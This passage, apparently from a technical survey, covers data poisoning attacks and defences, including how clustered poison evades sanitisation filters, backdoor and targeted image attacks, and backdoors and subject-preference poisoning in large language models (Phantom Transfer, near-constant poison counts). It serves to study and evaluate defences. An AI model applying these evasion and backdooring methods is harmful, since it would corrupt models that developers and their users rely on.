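The simplest way to poison a classifier is to flip the labels of randomly chosen training examples, so that a spam filter, for instance, learns from some spam labelled as legitimate and some legitimate email labelled as spam. Random flipping is a convenient baseline because it needs no optimisation, but it does little damage per flipped example, since random errors pull the model's parameters in many directions and partly cancel out. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes that random flips can be far from the most harmful choice, but finding the most harmful set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so researchers rely on approximations. A filter that withstands random flips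 can handle careless labelling, but it may still fail against a deliberate attack, which is much harder to withstand.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried a more selective version, in which the attacker picks which examples to flip. It did much less harm than attacks that also choose the contents of the poisoned examples. Those attacks solve an optimisation problem with two levels:

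choose P to maximise: test error of θ̂

where θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

C is the clean training data, P is the poison, and L is the training loss. The attacker may add only a limited number of examples. The defender trains a model on C and P combined (the inner level), and the attacker looks for the P that makes this model perform worst (the outer level).

In evasion, the attacker changes an image while θ stays fixed. Here each candidate P has its own θ̂, and only training reveals what it is. An attacker can still use gradients:

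1. Train the model on the clean data and the current poison.
2. Calculate how a small change to a poisoned example would shift the trained parameters, and how that shift would change the test loss.
3. Change the poisoned examples in the direction that raises the test loss.
4. Retrain and repeat.

Step 2 multiplies two derivatives, ∂L/∂θ̂ and ∂θ̂/∂x. The second takes more computation because it describes how the result of a whole training run depends on one example.

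A filter makes the problem harder. The defender trains only on the set F of examples that the filter accepts, so the inner level becomes L(θ; (C ∪ P) ∩ F). The defender has to work out F from data that include the poison, so the attacker can influence both the model and the filter.

### Five filters and what they assume

Data sanitisation usually gives each training example a score for how unusual it is and removes the highest scorers. Koh and colleagues tested five scoring rules:

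| Rule | Score for an example x with label y | Assumption about poison |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | Distance from x to the average of all examples labelled y | It lies far from the rest of its class |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class centres | It is unusual in the direction that separates the classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | It is isolated |
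| Training loss | Loss on x of a model trained on all the data, poison included | The model fits it badly |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | Size of the part of x that the data's main patterns leave unexplained | It doesn't share the patterns of most examples |

The slab rule exists because the class-centre rule treats all directions alike. If the filter compares emails by their counts of 5,000 words, unusual counts for the few words that matter most may hardly change the total distance. The SVD rule relies on the counts of many words rising and falling together, as those of "meeting" and "agenda" might. A limited number of such patterns can reconstruct most of a normal email, and the score measures the part they can't reconstruct.

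Each assumption in the table is reasonable for accidental errors, such as a corrupted file or a mistyped label, but an attacker who knows the rule can try to make it false.

### Three per cent poison against the filters

Koh and colleagues did this for linear support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that give each word a weight and add the weights up. One dataset contained emails from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing. Another contained film reviews from the website IMDB, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing.

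The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails for Enron. The filter then removed the most unusual 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately on the poisoned data and credited an attack only with the error it caused against the most effective filter. They developed three attacks:

| Attack | Test error, Enron | Test error, IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
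|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack follows the four gradient steps above. The other two attacks save time because the attacker chooses in advance which bad model the defender should end up with. To get this model's "decoy" parameters, the attacker trains on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels. The decoy parameters fit the clean training data fairly well but do badly on the test set. The attacker then looks for poison that makes ordinary training produce parameters close to the decoy.

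This search is much easier, because training stops where the gradients balance. Leaving aside the usual penalty on large parameters, the condition is:

(sum of ∇ℓ over the clean data) + (sum of ∇ℓ over the poison) = 0, at θ = decoy

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Once the attacker has chosen a decoy, the first sum is fixed for each parameter, so he only has to find poison that cancels it. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of optimisation theory, looks for the poison that comes closest to satisfying this equation. The min-max attack repeatedly adds examples that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well. For Enron, Koh and colleagues tried 48 decoys and kept the one that led to the highest test error.

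On the Enron test set of 1,035 emails, the min-max attack raised the number of errors from about 30 to about 245 with 124 poisoned training emails. The poisoned emails can have this much influence because the SVM's loss grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. One badly fitted example with a loss of 10 counts as much in training as twenty with a loss of 0.5. The gap between error rates of 22.5% and 23.7% is about 12 emails, too few to show that min-max is the stronger of the two fast attacks.

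None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the filters. When they adapted two of the attacks to respect the class-centre and slab limits, the error on Enron reached only about 10%. That is more than three times the error without poison, but anyone who had tested the filters with these attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

The results also depended heavily on the dataset. The influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. Both results agree with proven limits on the damage for those datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but call this speculation.

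The experiment favours the attacker, who knows how the defender trains the model and chooses his decoy using the same test set that later measures the damage. An attacker with only similar emails to practise on would probably do somewhat worse. Researchers can avoid reusing the test set by letting the attacker optimise on a validation set, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do.

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training method. They let the defender use a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or pass over the data only once. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter now prevented much of the damage. This filter depends on the model the defender trains, so an attacker who guesses that model wrongly may design poison that the model fits badly.

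Stronger regularisation, an alternative to filtering, generally made results worse against the class-centre filter. It penalises large parameters and so limits the influence of any single example, but it also gives the model less freedom to fit the poison and the clean data at once. The model therefore fits some of the clean data less well.

### How clustered poison passes

Koh and colleagues got past the nearest-neighbour filter by putting the poisoned examples close together. If an attacker places 62 copies of one strange email in the training set, each copy's fifth-nearest neighbour is another copy, at a distance of zero, so the filter would rate the copies as more normal than any genuine email.

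Clustering also helps against two other filters:

- **SVD.** When many examples are strange in the same way, their shared strangeness can become one of the data's main patterns, and the filter no longer counts it as unexplained.
- **Training loss.** The model gains little by fitting one odd example, but fitting one member of a cluster means fitting them all. The model therefore adapts to the cluster, and the loss on it falls. The decoy attacks make this more reliable by accepting only poison that the decoy fits well. If the attack succeeds, the defender's model resembles the decoy and fits the poison too.

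Clustering the poisoned examples need not make them less harmful, even though the attacker can no longer spread them out. Koh and colleagues proved this for two-class SVMs and logistic regression. Suppose the set of examples that the filter accepts for each class is fixed, and is convex, meaning that anything on a straight line between two accepted examples is also accepted. Then any model that an attacker can produce with many different poisoned examples can also be produced with just two distinct ones, one for each class, repeated as often as necessary. In practice the accepted set shifts with the poison, but the shift usually helps the attacker.

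A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can respond by adding random noise to each copy, small enough to keep the cluster tight. Text data gets some noise anyway, because word counts have to be whole numbers. If the optimisation produces a count of 0.4 for a word, the attacker has to round it to 0 or 1 at random, which spreads the cluster out. Koh and colleagues compensated by repeating each rounded example two or three times.

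Clustering the poison doesn't defeat the class-centre and slab filters, because adding 3% poison can't move a class's average very far. But that stability also helps the attacker, who can calculate in advance roughly where a filter's limit will be and place the poison just inside it. The class-centre filter was still essential, because without any limit on distance an attacker could use a few extremely remote examples to change the model almost at will. The influence attack would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters.

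Koh and colleagues didn't run all five filters together. A combination might catch a few more poisoned examples, especially those that random rounding pushes over a filter's limit. But it could also remove up to a quarter of the training data if each filter discarded a different 5%. Combining the filters probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacks are designed to satisfy all of them at once.

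It is less clear how far these results extend to neural networks. Koh and colleagues' method assumes that training finds the single best set of parameters, but a neural network can end up with different parameters each time it is trained. Poison that works with one random seed might fail with another. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* concluded in 2022 that practical indiscriminate attacks on deep networks were still an open problem. The attacks that worked altered a large part of the training set, which few attackers could do.

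### Poison that looks like ordinary noise

Regression models predict a number, such as the price of a house, and an attacker can hide poisoned records within the normal scatter of the training data. Suppose that house prices typically differ from a model's predictions by $20,000 in either direction. If 30% of the training records are poisoned with prices that are $20,000 too high, no single record looks odd, but the model's predictions rise by roughly $6,000.

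Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built an attack on this idea in January 2026. Their attacker knows the training data, the features, the type of model and its loss, but not which defence the victim uses. He chooses poison to maximise:

α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale the two terms so that neither dominates. To calculate the risk, they draw one line a standard deviation above the clean regression line and another the same distance below it, then multiply the poison's average squared distances from the two lines. The product is zero when all the poison lies on the same line, about as far from the clean prediction as ordinary data. The attacker considers only damage when α = 1, and almost only stealth when α = 0.1.

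They tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with up to 45% of the training data poisoned. That is far more than Koh and colleagues allowed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend it by pointing out that training data often come from large numbers of identical sensors, so an attacker who can break into one can break into many. The defences were:

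- **TRIM** fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats.
- **Huber regression** keeps every example but limits how much a large error counts.
- **SEVER** removes examples whose gradients stand out in an SVD.
- **Proda** fits models to many small random groups of examples, refits each to the examples it predicts best, and keeps the most accurate.
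- **DUTI** uses a small set of trusted examples to identify training examples that conflict with them.
- **BayesClean**, their own proposal, estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and removes examples that fall outside an interval around it.

The measure of success was the "defence gain", the percentage by which a defence reduces the model's mean squared error on test data. This differs from the recovered share. If poison raises the error from 0.10 to 0.20 and a defence lowers it to 0.15, the gain is 25%, although the defence has undone half the damage. A negative gain means the model would have done better without the defence.

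When the attacker cared only about damage, the existing defences often helped at low poison fractions, but some became harmful above about 15%. Against the stealthiest attack, most had a negative gain. That attack does less damage to an undefended model, so a negative gain there doesn't necessarily mean a large error. BayesClean did better than most of its rivals once poison made up more than 20–30% of the data. DUTI, which had the advantage of trusted examples, also did well except on the Boston data. The defences generally did worse on small neural networks than on linear models.

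TRIM fails because it relies on poisoned examples having larger errors than clean ones. With enough poison, the fitted line moves towards the poisoned examples, and the clean ones then have the larger errors. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when the poisoned fraction reached about 24%, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the exact number to look for.

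The negative gains are harder to interpret because some of the harm may come from the defences' settings rather than the methods themselves. Defences that need to know in advance how many examples to reject were set to discard 40% of the training set, apparently whatever the poison fraction. That is reasonable when 45% of the data are poisoned, but at 7.5% even a perfect detector would have to discard good examples amounting to about a third of the training set. On clean data, every discarded example would be good.

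BayesClean could have a similar problem. It kept only examples within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If that interval extends equally in both directions and the errors follow a normal distribution, it contains about 38% of clean examples. BayesClean's better results at high poison fractions are encouraging, but they don't establish that it can distinguish clean examples from poisoned ones. Comparing it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of choosing which data to remove.

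### A fair test of a filter

To test a filter fairly, the evaluator should set its threshold on separate clean data, for example at the score that 1% of clean examples exceed, and not change it afterwards. If he adjusts it after seeing which training examples are poisoned, he is using information that no real defender has. A rule that always removes a fixed percentage avoids this problem but guarantees mistakes. In the Enron experiment, removing 5% discards about 213 emails. At most 124 of these can be poison, so at least 89 are genuine.

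Clean data for this purpose can be expensive to collect, and an attacker may contaminate them. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could simply train on those and ignore the rest. Realistically, a defender has only a small trusted set. The evaluator should report the size of the set used in the test, because a filter tested with 1,000 trusted examples may be useless to a defender who has fifty.

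The evaluator should then report two detection rates beside the final accuracy:

recall = poisoned examples removed ÷ all poisoned examples

false-removal rate = clean examples removed ÷ all clean examples

Neither recall nor the false-removal rate can replace the accuracy of the retrained model. Recall weights all poisoned examples equally, and the false-removal rate does the same for clean ones. But the few poisoned examples that a filter misses may be the most harmful, and some clean examples are much harder to replace than others.

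Here is an invented case. A company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, of which 300 are poisoned. Of the 9,700 clean emails, 970 are in Welsh and the rest in English, and a tenth of the test emails are in Welsh too. A sanitiser removes 285 of the poisoned emails, a recall of 95%. It also removes 1,000 clean emails, a false-removal rate of about 10%. But 900 of those are in Welsh, because emails in a less common language look unusual to a rule that measures distance from the average. The evaluator trains five models, using the same poison wherever there is any:

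| Training data | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on Welsh | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 97% | 97.0% |
| Clean, sanitised | 97% | 35% | 90.8% |
| Poisoned | 93% | 93% | 93.0% |
| Poisoned, sanitised | 96% | 35% | 89.9% |
| Poisoned, 1,285 random emails removed | 93% | 91% | 92.8% |

The sanitiser finds 95% of the poison but lowers overall accuracy from 93.0% to 89.9%. Accuracy rises by three points on English, which adds 2.7 points to the overall figure, but falls by 58 points on Welsh, which subtracts 5.8. The recovered share is −78%, yet reporting only the recall would have made the sanitiser look successful.

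The random-removal control discards as many emails as the sanitiser did, but regardless of their contents, so about 3% of those left are still poisoned. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, so losing 1,285 emails does almost no harm in itself, and the damage comes from which emails the sanitiser chose. If random removal had also lowered accuracy to about 90%, the evaluator would have suspected that the sanitiser removed too many emails and tried a higher threshold. The control should remove the same number from each class as the sanitiser does, because a change in the balance between spam and legitimate email could also affect accuracy.

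In the run on clean data, the sanitiser lowers accuracy by 6.2 points. Someone who tests a sanitiser only on poisoned data may miss this loss and blame the attacker for all the remaining errors. The published rise in error on Enron, from 3% to 24%, compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned and filtered data, so it includes any errors that the filter itself causes.

Finally, the evaluator should design new poison against the sanitiser at the threshold it will use, and repeat every run with several seeds. Five training conditions with five seeds each require 25 models for each sanitiser and poison fraction. If that is too many, it is better to drop some poison fractions than the clean run or the random control, because the evaluator needs those two to tell why a sanitiser helped or failed.

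## Targeted and backdoor poisoning, where overall accuracy hardly moves

The owner of a spam filter will soon notice if it misclassifies a quarter of all email, so some poisoning attacks change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input, such as a photograph, and poisons the training data so that the finished model misclassifies it. He doesn't need to alter the photograph. In a backdoor attack, the poison teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small sticker or an unusual phrase. The attacker can then cause an error on almost any input by adding the trigger to it.

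### Why clean accuracy misses both attacks

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on photographs from the web and tests it on 10,000 others. Here are invented results for three versions of the training data:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | The attacker's chosen photograph | Images with a sticker that the model calls "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.00% | correct | 0.3% |
| Targeted poison | 94.98% | wrong | 0.3% |
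| Backdoor poison | 94.93% | correct | 97% |

The poisoned models make two and seven more errors than the clean one on the 10,000 test images. Sampling error is about ±0.4 points, and two models trained on the same clean data with different seeds could easily differ by more than seven errors. The ordinary test can't reveal the backdoor because none of its images has the sticker.

The recovered share is useless here too. A defence that raised accuracy from 94.93% to 95.00% would have a recovered share of 100%, even if the sticker still worked 97% of the time. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate:

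backdoor: triggered images that get the attacker's label ÷ triggered images tested

targeted: trials in which the chosen input gets the attacker's label ÷ trials

The backdoor test should leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class. Researchers should also measure the attack success rate on a clean model, because even a clean model will give some images the attacker's label by mistake. They still need to report clean accuracy beside it, because a defence could bring the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model.

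Measuring targeted poisoning takes much more computation than measuring backdoor poisoning. Researchers can test one backdoored model on thousands of triggered images, but a model poisoned to misclassify a single target provides only one success or failure. Every further trial needs a new target, new poison and another training run, so researchers have often run few trials. If an attack succeeds in seven of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%.

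### Published attacks under different conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) examined four attacks on image classifiers. Feature collision and convex polytope are targeted attacks, and the clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks are backdoors. All four are said to use poisoned images that look natural and carry plausible labels. In feature collision, for example, the attacker makes small changes to training images so that the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the target image. A model trained on the altered images tends to give the target their label.

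The original experiments had little in common. Those on convex polytope let each pixel value change by up to 25.5/255, while those on feature collision set no fixed limit and made one photograph of a cat unrecognisable. The experiments on these two attacks used 30 and 50 trials each, always on the same pre-trained models, and those on the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten on CIFAR-10. Several experiments were presented as transfer learning, in which a developer retrains part of a network on a different dataset from the one it was first trained on, but they used overlapping data for both stages.

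Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, with 100 random trials, and then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, a common network, as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
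| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pre-training on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

(Two figures match the original setting because the original experiment already met that condition. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope under standard training.)

"Standard training methods" are little more than the most common training algorithm and random flipping and cropping of the images, which most developers use anyway. With these methods, no attack succeeded much more than half the time. The ranking of the attacks also changed from row to row. Feature collision did best in the original settings but failed almost completely against ResNet-18.

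Targeted attacks also depended on knowing the exact image. When the researchers flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's fell to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook his car can't know which picture the camera will take, so the original figures overstate the threat these attacks pose in the physical world.

Schwarzschild and colleagues report that success also depends heavily on which pair of classes the attacker uses. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with the aeroplane target and frog poison its inventors had favoured, compared with 92% for random pairs. The gap for convex polytope was five points, which could be due to chance. Testing random pairs showed that the inventors' choices had not inflated the success rates of these two attacks.

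### One protocol for six attacks

For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the targets and the images to be poisoned at random from a fixed seed, so every attack faced the same choices. They limited pixel changes to 8/255 and backdoor patches to 5 × 5 pixels, and used standard training throughout. In the transfer test, the victim had a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 were poisoned. In the other test, the victim trained a new network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 poisoned. The poison fraction was therefore 1% in both. The researchers added two newer targeted attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, and ran 100 trials per test:

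| Attack | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

(An appendix gives somewhat lower transfer rates for four of the attacks, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision.)

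The four older attacks, which had succeeded 69–92% of the time in their original settings, were nearly harmless to a network trained from scratch. The newer attacks show that such a network can still be vulnerable. Witches' Brew was designed for training from scratch, and its 26% success rate is an average over three architectures. It succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had used to design the poison, but in only 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on which architecture is tested.

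On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against models trained from scratch, and Witches' Brew in 32%. There were only 25 trials, so the difference is 11 successes against eight.

### Adversarial training with poisoned images

Adversarial training can be adapted to poisoning by showing the model poisoned images during training instead of evasive ones. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, do this for every batch of training images:

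1. Split the batch at random. About three quarters of the images will act as poison and the rest as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, and run a short poisoning attack that alters the poison images to push the model towards that label.
3. Train the model on the altered images and the targets, all with their original labels.

The defender doesn't know which input a real attacker has chosen, so he practises on random ones. He needs no trusted clean data. To save time, he runs the attack in step 2 for only five steps, where a real attacker might take 250.

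Each success rate comes from 20 trials, and each trial has a random target or trigger, fresh poison and a newly trained model. Where possible the attacks were adaptive, with the attacker training his own copy of the model using the same defence. These are some of the results when the defender practised against the same attack that he later faced:

| Attack and victim | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
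|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, training from scratch | 90% | 0% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| MetaPoison, training from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 86.1% | 81.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, retraining all layers | 80% | 0% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, retraining the last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Witches' Brew does much better here than in the unified benchmark, partly because Geiping and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, twice the benchmark's limit. They chose strong attacks because almost any defence can stop a weak one.

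Twenty trials are enough to show that 90% and 0% differ, but no successes in 20 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The difference between 5% and 10% is only one success in 20. The defence also worked against attacks that weren't used in its training. Training against Witches' Brew reduced the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate to 3.3%, which is lower than training against that backdoor itself achieved.

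Defending against Witches' Brew, which targets one image, lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 370 extra errors per 10,000 images. A bank might accept those errors if misclassifying the target image would let a thief in, but a photo-sorting service probably wouldn't. Training with the defence also took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

Simple filters sometimes do better than adversarial training. Against Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting, two filters that look for unusual groups in the network's internal representations reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0%. They kept accuracy at 91–92% and added almost no time, whereas adversarial training left attack success at 10% and accuracy at 88.6%. However, the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which helped them somewhat.

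The filters that worked against Bullseye Polytope failed against a visible 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the training images. The patch succeeded 70–80% of the time on undefended models and 69–87% of the time after filtering. The filters also lowered accuracy from about 92% to between 77% and 81%. A simple form of adversarial training, which pastes in patches from other images in the batch, cut the attack's success rate to about 26% and kept accuracy above 91%.

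### Filters against nineteen newer attacks

More recent attacks target models that learn from pairs of images and text, such as captioned photographs. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compared their own filter with three others on 19 attack configurations:

| Filter | Average recall | Lowest and highest recall | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 90% and 100% | 5.4% |
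| VDC | 46.9% | 0% and 99% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 0% and 100% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 0% and 50% | 3.8% |

CLIPScore removes pairs whose text doesn't match the image. It caught every poisoned example in one simple attack and none in two attacks that use plausible pairs. TraceGuard looks for patterns that many examples share, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated images. The idea is that a small amount of poison can only succeed if its examples push the model in the same direction, which tends to leave a common trace. The filter sets how much data to remove without being given the poison fraction.

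After filtering, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations, but high recall didn't guarantee this. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, and the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found, which left the success rate at 79%. Removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed was enough for the attack to work.

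The evaluation of TraceGuard also included random-removal controls for three attacks, with three training seeds each. On BadCLIP++, removing the same number of examples at random left the attack's success rate at 89%, compared with 4% for TraceGuard, so the choice of examples mattered, not the smaller dataset. Results for another attack, the Text-Guided Backdoor, varied widely between seeds. Its success rate averaged 34% with no defence, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 28% after random removal, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

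TraceGuard's developers ran this comparison using the rival filters' published settings, which may not suit every attack on the list.

### Why an adapted attack needs an undefended run

Li and colleagues then considered an attacker who knew how TraceGuard works and could vary the wording in the poisoned text, change the images so that they had different neighbours, or do both.

For the Text-Guided Backdoor, rewording alone, with two alternative phrasings, cut detection recall from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For BadCLIP++, rewording alone did not change recall, but changing both images and text reduced it to 1%.

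Judged by recall, BadCLIP++ is the worse failure. But the changes that hid the poison in the adapted version also weakened the attack, cutting its success rate from 87% to 8% even with no filter.

This is why evaluators have to run an adapted attack on an undefended model too. If they ran it only on the defended model and saw it succeed 8% of the time, compared with 87% for the original attack, they might conclude that the filter was catching nearly everything when it was catching almost nothing. If they looked only at recall, they would make the opposite mistake and call the filter useless.

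The filter still helped, because the attacker had to choose between a strong version of the attack, which the filter removes, and a disguised version, which hardly works. The most important figure for the model's owner is the highest success rate that any version achieves against the defended model. For BadCLIP++, the reworded versions reached 4–9%, and the fully disguised one could probably do little better than the 8% it achieved without the defence. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, the attacker reached at least 16.5%, about half the attack's usual rate against an undefended model. Both figures could rise if someone finds a better disguise.

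TraceGuard also missed BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested fractions below 5%, so an attacker may be able to evade it by using less poison, provided the attack still works. It removed 5–10% of the examples from datasets that contained no poison, and 20% from a clean dataset drawn from mixed sources.

### Phantom Transfer and the fully informed defender

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing an attack in advance is enough to defend against it, using an attack on large language models. The poisoned training examples look like ordinary short answers to everyday questions, but a model trained on them comes to favour a subject the attacker has chosen.

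The researchers used four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. To measure success, they asked each trained model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. They trained four different models for each combination of subject and data treatment. There were six treatments, making 96 trained models in all. One treatment, a control, removed 10% of the examples at random.

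Two of the defences come in a basic and an "oracle" version. In the basic version, the defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the subject, while in the oracle version the defender knows both. The word-frequency filter removes examples containing suspiciously common words, and in its oracle version the defender also has a clean version of the dataset for comparison. The other filter uses a language model as a judge, and in its oracle version the defender gives the judge a full description of the attack. The last defence has another language model paraphrase every answer.

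| Treatment of the poisoned data | What the defender knows | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | neither method nor subject | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter | the whole attack | 53% |
| Language-model judge | neither method nor subject | 53% |
| Language-model judge | the whole attack | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | | 36% |

Models trained on clean data named the subject 0.25% of the time. Paraphrasing was the only treatment with a clear effect, and it beat random removal in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and subject. The fully informed judge beat random removal in 14 pairings but did better than no treatment in only nine, which shows why the control is useful. Random removal presumably didn't strengthen the attack, so the five-point difference between it and no treatment gives an idea of how much these averages vary by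 chance.

Both basic versions of the filters found every example of an ordinary backdoor that relied on a fixed trigger word. But on Phantom Transfer, none of the filters removed more than 6% of the data, and the basic versions removed about as much from a clean dataset. Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on one of the models. Four left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, stopped the attack for Stalin but left the other three subjects at 34–56%.

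Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about filters. First, every example in the training data was poisoned. A filter that removes 6% of such a dataset leaves one that is still 100% poisoned, so removing single examples could hardly have worked. A real defender would do best to reject the whole dataset, which requires only suspecting that something is wrong with it. Second, the threat model fits a developer who downloads a complete dataset from an attacker better than one who collects data from many sources.

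Second, overall performance did fall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on the clean version of the data and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions used in the table. GPT-4.1 fell from 70% to between 50% and 64%. The drops were much smaller for poison from another source, so the attack doesn't depend on them. A defender with no clean version for comparison might also attribute a drop to the training in short answers. Still, checking general performance would have given a defender reason to look more closely at most of these models.

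Questioning the finished model was another partial check. When the researchers asked the poisoned models directly what they liked, a language-model judge flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questioning worked considerably less well on a backdoored version, where the preference appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

### Poison count or poison fraction?

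Most poisoning papers state the attacker's budget as a poison fraction, which assumes that 1% of a small dataset is comparable to 1% of a large one. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked by holding the fraction at 1% and changing the size of the dataset, with each attack in its original setting:

| Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
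|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack appears to be the strongest on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest, so two papers that both report "1% poison" may not be comparable.

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful backdoor stayed almost the same across these models.

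If an attacker had to poison a fixed fraction of the data, the largest dataset would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Suppose that 100 documents, or 0.01%, are enough to poison a collection of one million. A collection of 43 million would then take 4,300. If the number of documents matters instead, 100 are still enough, although they make up only 0.0002% of the larger collection. In that case, a developer can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

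By contrast, Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 among 6,000, a poisoned fraction of 40% in both cases. A likely explanation is that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so extra clean documents don't contradict the backdoor. Phantom Transfer instils a general preference for one subject, with no trigger, so every clean example can pull the model back towards its ordinary answers. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

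The number of poisoned examples also reflects an attacker's effort better than the fraction does, since he must write and publish each document. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and found that no single website supplied more than 14 of them. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would poison only 0.01% of the data, far below the 1% used in their benchmark. The limit in guarantees that rely on splitting the training data into parts is also a number of poisoned examples. A paper that gives both this number and the size of the dataset lets readers work out the fraction.

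## Measuring what an oracle attack learns from a model

An oracle attack doesn't change a model's accuracy, so researchers measure leakage instead. They mostly use membership inference to measure leakage of training data, because a yes-or-no answer about whether each record was in the training data is easy to score. Model inversion can reveal more, but a partly reconstructed record is harder to mark as right or wrong. Researchers measure leakage of the model itself by how closely the attacker's copy matches the original.

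### Membership inference and the likelihood-ratio attack

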